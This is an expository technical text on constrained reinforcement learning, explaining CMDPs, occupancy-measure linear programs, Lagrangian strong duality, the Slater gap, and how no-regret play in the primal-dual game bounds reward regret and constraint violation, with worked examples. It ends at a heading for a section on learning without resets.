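# Constrained reinforcement learning as a two-player zero-sum game, and what regret in the game guarantees

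## Constrained reinforcement learning, Lagrange multipliers and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to choose a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible. Many practical tasks also limit other quantities, such as the energy a device may use or the money a department may spend. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while staying within these limits. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph.

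A common way to solve a CMDP is to penalise policies for exceeding the limit. An algorithm multiplies the overrun by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It looks for a policy that does well at the current weight, then raises the weight if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it if the policy stayed below. This amounts to a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player picks policies, the other picks weights, and each gains what the other loses. If, over many rounds, each player does almost as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight, then under certain conditions their play also yields nearly optimal reward and nearly respects the limits in the original problem.

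### The constrained problem

A finite-horizon CMDP has finitely many states and actions, and every episode lasts H steps. At step h the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r_h(s,a) and incurs a cost c_h(s,a), both usually between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability p_h(s′|s,a). The starting state comes from a fixed distribution μ. A policy π specifies, for each step and state, the probability π_h(a|s) of each action. Its two value functions, V_r(π) and V_c(π), are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of an episode under π. The problem is to

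maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where b is the limit, and π* denotes a solution. The limit applies to an expectation, so a single unlucky episode can exceed it without the policy breaking the constraint. With several constraints, each has its own cost and limit; a single one is enough to show the ideas. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use this finite-horizon model, except that they minimise a cost where the formula above maximises a reward. Other authors let episodes run forever and discount later steps by a factor γ below 1, in which case 1/(1−γ) plays roughly the role of H.

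Road maintenance is a good early example. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes how Arizona chose repairs for its 7,400 miles of highway. The state is the condition of a stretch of road, and the action is the maintenance it gets this year. Traffic and weather then wear the surface down at random. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the system, the aim was to minimise the agency's total spending while keeping the network at specified standards. In the notation above, money saved is the reward, and road in poor condition is the cost that must stay under a limit. The system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget.

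### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without a constraint, dynamic programming solves the problem. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it computes the best value obtainable from each state,

V*_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s,a) + expected V*_{h+1}(s′) },

and the policy takes a maximising action everywhere. This works because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there on. The result is a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state at once.

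A limit on expected cost breaks this logic, since whether the agent can afford a costly action in one state depends on how much it spends in all the others, weighted by how often it visits them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, has an example small enough to solve by hand. An episode consists of one decision. In the left-hand state the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right-hand state it can only stay put, with reward 1 and cost −1, which is a credit against the limit. The limit is b = 0. Suppose an episode starts on the left with probability 2/3, and let x be the probability that the agent moves when it is there. Then

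V_r = (2/3)x + 1/3 and V_c = (2/3)x − 1/3.

Always moving has a cost of 1/3, which breaks the limit. Never moving is safe but earns only 1/3. Moving with probability 1/2 meets the limit exactly and earns 2/3, twice what the best safe deterministic policy earns. The best x also depends on the starting distribution, and falls to 1/3 if three quarters of episodes start on the left. So the best behaviour on the left depends on how often episodes start on the right, which backward induction cannot take into account. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) goes further and shows that a constrained problem's only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

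For long-run average reward, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with m constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most m states, provided every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of states. Medury and Madanat point out in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems* that the method used in Arizona relied on randomised policies to accommodate budget constraints. For a road network, randomising can mean repairing a certain fraction of the miles in a given condition. Randomising is harder to defend where each decision affects a person, but forbidding it makes the problem computationally harder too. The blog post proves that merely checking whether some deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected.

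### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Altman's route around dynamic programming changes the unknown. In place of the policy, the optimisation runs over its occupancy measure q, where q_h(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Because expectations add up,

V_r(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a) and V_c(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a),

with both sums over all h, s and a. The constrained problem becomes a linear program: maximise Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a) over all q that satisfy

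- Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a) ≤ b, the limit on expected cost;
- Σ_a q_1(s,a) = μ(s) for every s, so that episodes start as they should;
- Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p_{h−1}(s|s′,a′) q_{h−1}(s′,a′) for every s and every h from 2 to H, so that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having arrived there;
- q_h(s,a) ≥ 0.

Any q that meets the last three conditions is the occupancy measure of the policy π_h(a|s) = q_h(s,a) / Σ_{a′} q_h(s,a′). If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches state s at step h, and π_h(·|s) can be any distribution over actions.

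Reward and cost are therefore linear in q, but they are not linear, or even concave, in the policy. For example, a two-step task might give a reward of 1 if the agent chooses "go" twice and 0 otherwise, where choosing "stop" at the first step leads to a dead end. A policy that chooses "go" with probability x at each step has expected reward x². Always choosing "go" gives 1 and never choosing it gives 0, but the policy halfway between them gives 1/4, less than their average of 1/2. Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives a policy that chooses "go" with probability 1/2 at the first step and, if it did, always chooses "go" again, so its expected reward is 1/2.

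*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every policy that is optimal without the constraint breaks the limit, then the constrained optimum meets the limit exactly. This follows from the same averaging, because if the constrained optimum were strictly within the limit, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure would raise the reward without breaking the limit.

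An agent can also average policies without computing any occupancy measure. A mixed policy draws one policy at random from a list at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use mixed policies throughout, because the expected reward and cost of a mixed policy are the averages of those on the list. Conversely, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when the occupancy measure of a randomised policy splits into a weighted average of those of deterministic ones. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that mixed policies have practical drawbacks. Using one requires storing every policy on the list, and the guarantee holds only on average over the draw,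 so the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly.

### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The Lagrangian combines reward and constraint into one number,

L(π,λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy player chooses π to maximize the game's payoff, the Lagrangian L(π,λ), and the multiplier player chooses λ to minimize it. Suppose the policy player commits first. If its policy exceeds the limit, the multiplier player can drive the payoff to minus infinity by raising λ without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the multiplier player's best choice is λ = 0, and the payoff is V_r(π). The policy player should therefore pick the highest-reward policy that stays within the limit, so max_π min_λ L(π,λ) is the constrained problem.

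Reversing the order gives the dual problem, min_λ max_π L(π,λ). It is attractive because, for a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc (the term λb does not depend on the policy). A policy that solves this problem is a best response to λ. In the dual, the policy is chosen after λ, which is never a disadvantage, so the dual value is at least the constrained optimum. Strong duality means that the two are equal.

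Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for bounded rewards, even with continuous states and actions, when some policy satisfies every constraint strictly. Their key object is the best reward as a function of the limit. Write P(u) for the highest reward attainable when the limit is b + u. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy with the average of the two rewards and a cost no higher than the average limit. P is therefore concave, and a straight line touches it at u = 0 and lies above it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of this line. A policy π that overruns the original limit by u = V_c(π) − b earns at most P(u), so

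L(π,λ*) = V_r(π) − λ*u ≤ P(u) − λ*u ≤ P(0) = V_r(π*).

With the multiplier set to λ*, no policy achieves a payoff above the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero. The derivation also shows that λ* is the rate at which the optimal reward rises as the limit loosens, which is 1 in the two-state example. With finitely many states, linear programming duality gives the same result. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the dual program, whose unknowns are the multipliers and one number per state. The state numbers act as a value function for the reward adjusted by the multipliers.

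Paternain and colleagues' strong duality theorem applies to the set of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. They show that the loss from this restriction is small if the network can closely approximate any policy, because an error of at most ε in the action probabilities at each state changes the discounted occupancy measure by at most ε/(1−γ) in total. The problem is more serious in robust settings, where the transition probabilities are uncertain and a policy must meet its constraints in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the duality gap may not close in these settings.

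Even when λ* is known, a best response to it can violate the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) comes close to saying otherwise when it describes constrained reinforcement learning as no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the optimal multipliers. In the two-state example, the Lagrangian is (2/3)x(1 − λ) + (1 + λ)/3, which does not depend on x when λ* = 1. Every policy is then a best response, including the one that always breaks the limit. When λ is slightly below 1, the only best response is always to move, and when it is slightly above 1, the only best response is never to move, so no multiplier has x = 1/2 as its only best response. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays uniformly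 at random, but only uniform play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The solution to the CMDP is a saddle point, a pair (π*, λ*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

### The Slater gap and the size of the multiplier

The proof of strong duality assumed a policy that satisfies the constraint strictly. This is Slater's condition. Let π̄ be such a policy, and let ξ > 0 be its margin, so that V_c(π̄) ≤ b − ξ. The margin ξ is the Slater gap, and it controls how large the optimal multiplier can be:

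V_r(π*) = max_π L(π,λ*) ≥ L(π̄,λ*)

L(π̄,λ*) = V_r(π̄) − λ*(V_c(π̄) − b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ

and hence λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The first line follows from strong duality, and the second uses the margin. Efroni and colleagues prove the corresponding bound on the sum of the multipliers when there are several constraints. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most H/ξ, which is the form of the bound in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024). In the two-state example, the policy of never moving has margin 1/3 and earns 1/3 less than the optimum, so the bound is 1, which equals λ*. If even the safest policy is only slightly within the limit, ξ is small and the bound becomes very large.

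The bound matters because it means the multiplier player can be restricted to an interval [0,Λ] instead of all non-negative numbers. The value of the game stays the same as long as the cap Λ is at least λ*. With this cap, the minimax theorem applies. As Miryoosefi and colleagues state it, the order of play does not matter if the payoff is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, and both choose from convex, compact sets (compact here means closed and bounded). The Lagrangian meets the payoff condition because it is linear in q and in λ, and the occupancy measures form a convex, compact set. The argument would fail if the game were written in terms of π, because the payoff is not concave in π.

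### Online learning and regret

The minimax theorem establishes that a solution exists. To find one, algorithms play the game repeatedly, and the theory of online learning describes how well a player can do against an opponent whose moves it cannot predict. In round k = 1, …, K a learner picks a point λ_k from a convex set. Only then does it see a convex loss function ℓ_k, and it suffers the loss ℓ_k(λ_k). Its regret is

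Σ_k ℓ_k(λ_k) − min_λ Σ_k ℓ_k(λ),

its total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose regret is sublinear: it grows more slowly than K, so that the average per round goes to zero whatever losses arrive. The name is a little generous, since the total may still grow forever.

The simplest example is online gradient descent, due to Martin Zinkevich in 2003. After each round the learner takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss it has just seen, and if this takes it outside the permitted set it returns to the nearest point inside. For the multiplier player the loss is L(π_k,λ), and the rule becomes

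λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η(V_c(π_k) − b), cut back to [0,Λ],

with step size η. The price rises after an overrun and falls otherwise, as one would expect.

To bound the regret, write g_k = V_c(π_k) − b and compare with any fixed λ in [0,Λ]. In round k the player loses (λ − λ_k)g_k more than λ would have lost. Cutting back to the interval never increases the distance to λ, so expanding the square (λ_{k+1} − λ)² gives

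(λ − λ_k)g_k ≤ [(λ_k − λ)² − (λ_{k+1} − λ)²]/(2η) + ηg_k²/2.

When we sum over the rounds, all the squared distances cancel except the first and the last. If D is the diameter of the permitted set and G is the largest possible gradient, the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²K/2, which equals DG√K when η = D/(G√K). Here D = Λ and G is at most H, so the regret is at most ΛH√K. Cutting the average regret tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. A small Slater gap makes all these bounds worse because it forces a large cap Λ.

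The policy player has a regret too. It maximises, so the signs reverse: max_π Σ_k L(π,λ_k) − Σ_k L(π_k,λ_k).

### Reward regret and constraint violation

Regret in the game is not what the user of a constrained policy cares about, although the two players' regrets turn out to bound quantities that are. One of these is the reward regret,

Σ_k (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)),

the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Single terms can be negative, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than π*. The corresponding total for the constraint is the signed violation,

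Σ_k (V_c(π_k) − b),

in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Divided by K, it is exactly the amount by which a mixed policy drawn uniformly from π_1, …, π_K exceeds the limit. If the signed violation is sublinear, then, this mixed policy comes as close to satisfying the constraint as one likes, given enough rounds.

The stricter measures count only the positive terms. The strong violation is Σ_k [V_c(π_k) − b]₊ and the strong regret is Σ_k [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)]₊, where [x]₊ is the larger of x and 0. An upper bound on either strong total also bounds the corresponding signed total from above, but an upper bound on the signed total need not bound the strong one.

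## How regret in the game bounds reward loss and constraint violation

We can bound the reward regret and the signed violation by adding the two players' regrets and choosing a suitable comparator for the multiplier player. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) uses this argument for problems whose limit is zero and whose starting state changes from episode to episode. The version below assumes one starting distribution and allows any limit b.

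### Adding the two regrets

Suppose the players have chosen policies π_1, …, π_K and multipliers λ_1, …, λ_K, none of them negative. Compare the policy player with π*, the solution of the constrained problem:

R_p = Σ_k [L(π*,λ_k) − L(π_k,λ_k)].

This is never more than the regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, so a bound on that regret covers R_p as well. Compare the multiplier player with some fixed λ ≥ 0, to be chosen later:

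R_d(λ) = Σ_k [L(π_k,λ_k) − L(π_k,λ)].

The payoffs that the players actually obtained, L(π_k,λ_k), appear in both sums with opposite signs, so they cancel when we add:

R_p + R_d(λ) = Σ_k [L(π*,λ_k) − L(π_k,λ)].

Because π* respects the limit and λ_k is not negative,

L(π*,λ_k) = V_r(π*) − λ_k(V_c(π*) − b) ≥ V_r(π*).

Writing out L(π_k,λ) as well gives the combined inequality

Σ_k [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)] + λ Σ_k [V_c(π_k) − b] ≤ R_p + R_d(λ).

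On the left are the reward regret and λ times the signed violation. Setting λ = 0 removes the violation and leaves

reward regret ≤ R_p + R_d(0).

The violation takes one more step. No choice of λ removes the reward regret from the left-hand side, and the reward regret can be very negative, so a large violation could hide behind a large gain in reward. The saddle point puts a limit on that gain. No policy has a payoff above V_r(π*) when the multiplier is λ*, so for every k

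V_r(π_k) − λ*(V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ V_r(π*).

Summed over the rounds, this becomes

Σ_k [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)] ≥ −λ* Σ_k [V_c(π_k) − b].

In other words, the policies can beat π* only by overrunning the limit, and they gain at most λ* in reward for each unit of overrun. Putting this into the combined inequality gives

(λ − λ*) Σ_k [V_c(π_k) − b] ≤ R_p + R_d(λ),

and with λ = λ* + 1,

signed violation ≤ R_p + R_d(λ*+1).

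If both players have sublinear regret, the reward regret and the signed violation also grow sublinearly. The multiplier player's regret has to be small against two fixed choices, 0 and λ* + 1, so a no-regret learner on an interval [0,Λ] that contains both is enough.

For example, suppose the policy player best-responds in every round, so R_p ≤ 0, and the multiplier player uses online gradient descent, with regret at most ΛH√K. With H = 10, λ* = 10 and Λ = 20, the reward regret is at most 200√K, and the inequality with λ = Λ bounds the signed violation by 200√K/(20 − 10) = 20√K. It therefore takes 40,000 rounds to guarantee an average overrun below 0.1, and 4 million to guarantee an average reward loss below 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and a particular run may do far better.

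### What the proof needs

The inequalities hold for any sequence of policies and non-negative multipliers, however the players choose them. The players can move simultaneously, or one can see the other's choice first. The result is therefore a reduction, so anyone can substitute a better online learner or reinforcement learning algorithm and use its regret bound in the same inequalities. If the policy player finds a best response only to within ε in each round, then R_p ≤ εK, which adds at most ε per round to both bounds.

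The regrets must be defined using the true values V_r(π_k) and V_c(π_k). An agent that estimates these values from experience may have low regret according to its estimates but high true regret, so a proof for such an agent must also bound the estimation error.

The bound on reward regret uses only the facts that π* respects the limit and that the multipliers are nonnegative. The bound on violation also needs an optimal multiplier λ*, which linear programming duality supplies for any feasible problem with finitely many states, even without Slater's condition. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) likewise proves strong duality for long-run average rewards without Slater's condition, then uses the condition to bound the optimal multiplier.

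If strong duality fails, the reward bound does not change, but the violation bound gets weaker. Let λ* now denote the best multiplier, and suppose it leaves a duality gap Δ, so that some policy's payoff exceeds V_r(π*) by Δ. The violation bound becomes R_p + R_d(λ*+1) + ΔK, and the added term ΔK grows linearly in K. In the robust settings where the gap may not close, no-regret play therefore still bounds the reward loss but may violate the constraint by a fixed amount per round.

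### Several constraints

With m constraints, each has its own multiplier, and λ(V_c(π) − b) becomes Σ_i λ_i(V_{c,i}(π) − b_i). The proof changes only in the choice of λ. To bound the violation of constraint i, we compare the multiplier player with the vector obtained by adding 1 to the i-th entry of λ*. The terms in λ* cancel as before, and the signed violation of constraint i is at most R_p plus the multiplier player's regret against this vector.

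A single cap Λ on the sum of the multipliers is often more convenient than one cap for each. In this case, compare the multiplier player with the choice that puts all of Λ on the constraint with the largest total overrun. Call that overrun G. The policies' gain over π* is at most Σ_i λ*_i times G, because no other constraint has a larger overrun, and so

G ≤ (R_p + R_d) / (Λ − Σ_i λ*_i),

where R_d is the regret against that choice. Efroni and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for convex optimisation in general, adapting a textbook theorem of Amir Beck. If a point's loss in the objective plus ρ times its worst overrun is at most δ, its worst overrun is at most δ/(ρ − Σ_i λ*_i). When ρ is at least twice the sum of the optimal multipliers, this is at most 2δ/ρ. (Their statement of the theorem omits the factor of 2 that appears at the end of their proof.)

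*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the same game to train classifiers, with classification error in place of lost reward. One of its fairness requirements, demographic parity, is that the classifier give a positive answer at the same rate in every group. Each group adds two constraints, one against a rate above the overall rate and one against a rate below it. The multiplier player's best response is simple however many constraints there are. If the classifier satisfies them all, the player sets every multiplier to zero. Otherwise, it sets the most violated constraint's multiplier to the cap and the rest to zero.

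### A worked example

Let each episode consist of one decision in a single state. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is b = 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action with probability x has V_r = V_c = x, so the best policy has x = 0.5 and earns 0.5. The Lagrangian is

L = x − λ(x − 0.5) = x(1 − λ) + 0.5λ,

and λ* = 1. Below this value the best response is risky, above it the best response is safe, and at exactly 1 every policy does equally well.

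Suppose the policy player best-responds and chooses risky when tied. The multiplier player uses online gradient descent, starting from 0 with step size 0.1. Each risky round overruns the limit by 0.5 and raises the multiplier by 0.05, and each safe round lowers it by the same amount. The policy player chooses risky for the first 20 rounds, which raises the multiplier to 1. Round 21 is a tie, so the policy player chooses risky again and the multiplier rises to 1.05. In round 22 it chooses safe and the multiplier returns to 1. The two actions alternate from then on.

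After 1,000 rounds, the policy player has chosen risky 20 + 490 = 510 times and safe 490 times. The signed violation is 510 × 0.5 − 490 × 0.5 = 10, and the reward regret is 500 − 510 = −10. The players' regrets are as follows.

- In a risky round, π* would have done worse than the policy player by 0.5(1 − λ_k). This adds up to 5.25 over the first 20 rounds and is zero whenever λ_k = 1. In each of the 490 safe rounds the multiplier is 1.05 and π* would have done worse by 0.025, which makes 12.25 in all. Hence R_p = −17.5.
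- The multiplier player's regret is R_d(λ) = Σ_k (λ − λ_k)(V_c(π_k) − 0.5), which comes to 10λ + 7.5. Hence R_d(0) = 7.5 and R_d(2) = 27.5.

The theorem bounds the reward regret by −17.5 + 7.5 = −10 and the signed violation by −17.5 + 27.5 = 10. Both bounds hold with equality here because the optimal policy meets the limit exactly, which makes the λ_k term dropped in the proof zero, and because every policy has the same payoff at λ* = 1.

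If the game runs for 10,000 rounds with the same step size, the signed violation is still 10, and the average overrun falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The multiplier player's regret R_d(0), however, rises from 7.5 to 120, growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because the step size suits a game of about 1,000 rounds and should shrink for a longer one. Meanwhile, the policy player's regret R_p falls from −17.5 to −130, so the sum is still −10. The policy player, who moves second and knows the multiplier, does better than π* by as much as the multiplier player falls short. Sublinear regret for both players is sufficient but not necessary for the theorem to give a useful bound, because only the sum of the regrets matters.

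The bound also applies only to the total. In this run, 510 of the 1,000 episodes break the limit, with a strong violation of 255. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that strong violation can grow linearly even when signed violation is zero, and that its own guarantees on the totals do not make each episode safe during learning. The run does produce a good mixed policy, which draws one of the 1,000 policies at random and so takes the risky action with probability 0.51.

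### Average play as a near-solution

The idea of solving a game by having a no-regret learner play it predates its use in constrained reinforcement learning. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, study a game defined by a matrix of losses between 0 and 1. The learner chooses a row, or a probability for each row, and its opponent chooses a column. They note that it may be impossible to compute an optimal strategy by linear programming because the matrix is unknown or too large.

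The learner keeps a weight for every row and plays the rows in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each row's weight by β raised to the power of the loss that row would have incurred, where β is a number below 1. With n rows and a suitable β, the learner's average loss over K rounds exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln n / K) + (ln n)/K.

The constrained problem fits this form. The columns are the deterministic policies, and with a cap Λ on the multiplier there are only two rows, λ = 0 and λ = Λ. Any multiplier in between is a mixture of the two, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. With m constraints and a cap on the sum of the multipliers, there are m + 1 rows, one for each constraint and one for setting every multiplier to zero. Agarwal and colleagues update their multipliers this way, with exponential weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019)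 point out an advantage over gradient descent in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*: regret grows with the number of constraints as √(log m) rather than √m.

Now let the multiplier player be any no-regret learner on [0,Λ], and let the policy player best-respond to each λ_k. Write π̄ for the mixed policy that draws one of π_1, …, π_K uniformly, λ̄ for the average multiplier, v for the value of the game, and δ for the multiplier player's average regret against its best fixed choice. Since the policy player best-responds, the average payoff satisfies

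(1/K) Σ_k L(π_k,λ_k) = (1/K) Σ_k max_π L(π,λ_k) ≥ max_π L(π,λ̄) ≥ v.

The first inequality holds because choosing a new policy every round is at least as good as choosing one for all of them. By the definition of regret, the same average also satisfies

(1/K) Σ_k L(π_k,λ_k) = min_λ L(π̄,λ) + δ ≤ v + δ.

Together the two lines give

min_λ L(π̄,λ) ≥ v − δ and max_π L(π,λ̄) ≤ v + δ.

So the average play of both players is nearly optimal, with an error no larger than the multiplier player's average regret. Freund and Schapire also obtain a proof of the minimax theorem, because the chain of inequalities implies that the values under the two orders of play differ by at most δ, which can be made arbitrarily small. Their later journal paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, gives bounds that hold for any opponent and any number of rounds. Miryoosefi and colleagues state the averaging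 result for all payoffs that the minimax theorem covers, where the averages satisfy inequalities instead of the equalities above.

When Λ is at least λ*, v equals V_r(π*), and the statement about π̄ reads

V_r(π̄) − λ(V_c(π̄) − b) ≥ V_r(π*) − δ for every λ in [0,Λ].

This is the combined inequality divided by K, with R_p replaced by zero. The averaged form is a little weaker because it omits any gain the policy player gets from moving second. In the worked example with Λ = 2, δ is 27.5/1,000 = 0.0275, but the average policy's lowest payoff against any multiplier in [0,2] is 0.49, only 0.01 below the game's value of 0.5.

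The averages can also be used to decide when to stop. In the example, the best policy against the average multiplier, 1.014, obtains 0.507. This exceeds 0.49 by 0.017, so each average is at most 0.017 from optimal. Computing this bound takes one best response for each player and doesn't require knowing λ* or v. Agarwal and colleagues stop when neither player could gain more than a chosen amount by deviating from the averages, and Le and colleagues stop when the difference is small enough.

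### When the cap is too low

The theorem asks for small regret against λ* + 1, and a multiplier player whose cap is below that may not be able to achieve it. In the worked example, the payoffs for four values of the multiplier are:

| Multiplier | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

When Λ = 2 and the multiplier is either 0 or 2, the game is matching pennies. The policy player wins 1 if it plays risky against a multiplier of 0 or safe against a multiplier of 2, and nothing otherwise. Each player does best by mixing its two extremes equally, which gives x = 0.5 and λ = 1.

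With Λ = 0.8, risky is the better action whatever the multiplier player does. The policy player therefore chooses risky in every round and has no regret. The multiplier starts at 0, reaches 0.8 after 16 rounds and stays there. Since 0.8 is also the best fixed choice in hindsight, the multiplier player's regret is only 3.4, however long the game lasts. Yet the signed violation after 1,000 rounds is 500. The theorem still holds, but R_d(2) is now 603.4 and grows linearly, because the multiplier player cannot choose a value above 0.8.

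A cap of exactly λ* = 1 is not enough either. The game then has the correct value, 0.5, but once the multiplier reaches 1 the two actions are tied, so the policy player can keep choosing risky without regret. The multiplier player is already at its cap and cannot raise the penalty further. Always choosing risky and λ = 1 are a saddle point of the capped game, although the policy breaks the limit in every episode. Setting the cap to the Slater-gap bound on λ* can cause this failure. Here the safe action has margin 0.5 and earns 0.5 less than the optimum, so the bound is 0.5/0.5 = 1, exactly λ*.

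For any cap above λ*, the proof with λ = Λ gives

signed violation ≤ (R_p + R_d(Λ)) / (Λ − λ*).

The denominator, Λ − λ*, is the least the policy player loses per unit of overrun when the multiplier is at its cap, because each unit gains at most λ* in reward and incurs a penalty of Λ. If Λ is only slightly above λ*, this loss is small, so the policy player can break the limit often with little regret. The cap can be lower than λ* + 1, which is the choice that makes the denominator 1.

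### What a high cap costs

A very large cap can increase the policy player's regret, because the multiplier is part of that player's payoff. At multiplier λ, two policies can differ by H in reward and by λH in penalty, so the payoffs spread over a range of up to (1 + λ)H. A learner's regret usually grows with this range. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, give this as the reason methods of this kind must keep the multipliers bounded. The multiplier player's regret bound, ΛH√K, also grows with the cap.

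Suppose the players' regrets sum to at most C(1 + Λ)√K for some constant C. The reward bound is then proportional to 1 + Λ, and the violation bound to (1 + Λ)/(Λ − λ*). If λ* = 9, a cap of Λ = 10 makes both factors 11. Raising the cap to 19 is worthwhile, since it cuts the violation factor to 2 while increasing the reward factor only to 20. Raising it further to 99 makes the reward factor five times as large, at 100, but reduces the violation factor only to 1.1. For some learners, regret grows with the square of the payoff range. The violation factor is then (1 + Λ)²/(Λ − λ*), which is smallest at Λ = 2λ* + 1 and increases beyond it.

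In practice λ* is unknown, so the cap is set using the Slater gap ξ. Since λ* is at most H/ξ, a cap of 2H/ξ leaves a margin of at least H/ξ. Le and colleagues bound the number of rounds needed to bring the duality gap of the average play below a target, and their bound grows with the square of the cap.

If nothing at all is known about λ*, there is a cruder bound. The policies can beat π* by at most H per round, so the combined inequality with λ = Λ gives

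signed violation ≤ (HK + R_p + R_d(Λ)) / Λ.

With a fixed cap, the average overrun may now stay as high as H/Λ. This fits Le and colleagues' remark that an exact solution requires an infinite cap, although a finite cap is enough if it is known to exceed λ*. One way to avoid the problem is to raise the cap with the length of the game. If Λ = K^{1/4}, the reward bound is of order K^{1/4} × K^{1/2} = K^{3/4}, and the violation bound is of order K/K^{1/4} = K^{3/4}. Both are sublinear, though they grow faster than √K. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm whose regret and violation also grow as K^{3/4} in general, but as √K under a condition like Slater's.

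### Doing without a known gap

When rewards and costs come from a fixed distribution, an agent can spend some initial rounds estimating the Slater gap and use the estimate to set the cap. Bernasconi and colleagues show that it can also leave out the cap. They study repeated single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Their multiplier player uses gradient descent with a small step size, keeping the multipliers nonnegative but imposing no upper limit. They prove that, with high probability, the sum of the m multipliers never exceeds 13m/ξ, even though the algorithm does not know ξ.

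The reason is easiest to see with one constraint. In round k, the policy with margin ξ has a payoff of at least λ_kξ, while the policy played has a payoff of at most 1 − λ_k g_k, where g_k is its overrun. If the policy player's regret over some stretch of n rounds is at most R, then over that stretch

Σ λ_k g_k ≤ n − ξ Σ λ_k + R.

If the multiplier is at least 2/ξ throughout the stretch, the right-hand side is at most R − n. On a long stretch, the sum of the overruns weighted by the multiplier must therefore be negative, which pushes the multiplier back down. The argument needs the policy player to have low regret on every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game, since otherwise it could do very well early on and then play badly later while keeping its overall regret low. Low regret on every stretch also helps when payoffs change over time, where ordinary no-regret players can fail.

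A bounded multiplier limits the violation directly. Gradient descent adds η times the overrun in every round, and cutting back at zero can only raise the multiplier, so

signed violation ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ_1)/η.

In the worked example this is (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10, which is the exact figure. Bernasconi and colleagues choose a step size inversely proportional to m times the policy player's regret bound. Dividing their bound on the multipliers by this step size gives a violation of order m²/ξ times that regret bound. The agent does not need to know the gap, but a small gap makes the guarantee worse.

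*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) gives an argument that does not rely on the gap. In its setting there are no states, the constraints are random, and an adversary may choose the losses. The method adds a regulariser to the multiplier update, which keeps the multiplier stable even if no safe choice exists to push it down. For convex losses, the expected regret is of order √K and the expected violation is of order √K log K, so giving up Slater's condition does not force the slower K^{3/4} rate in this setting.

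## Learning without resets: one game for many start states

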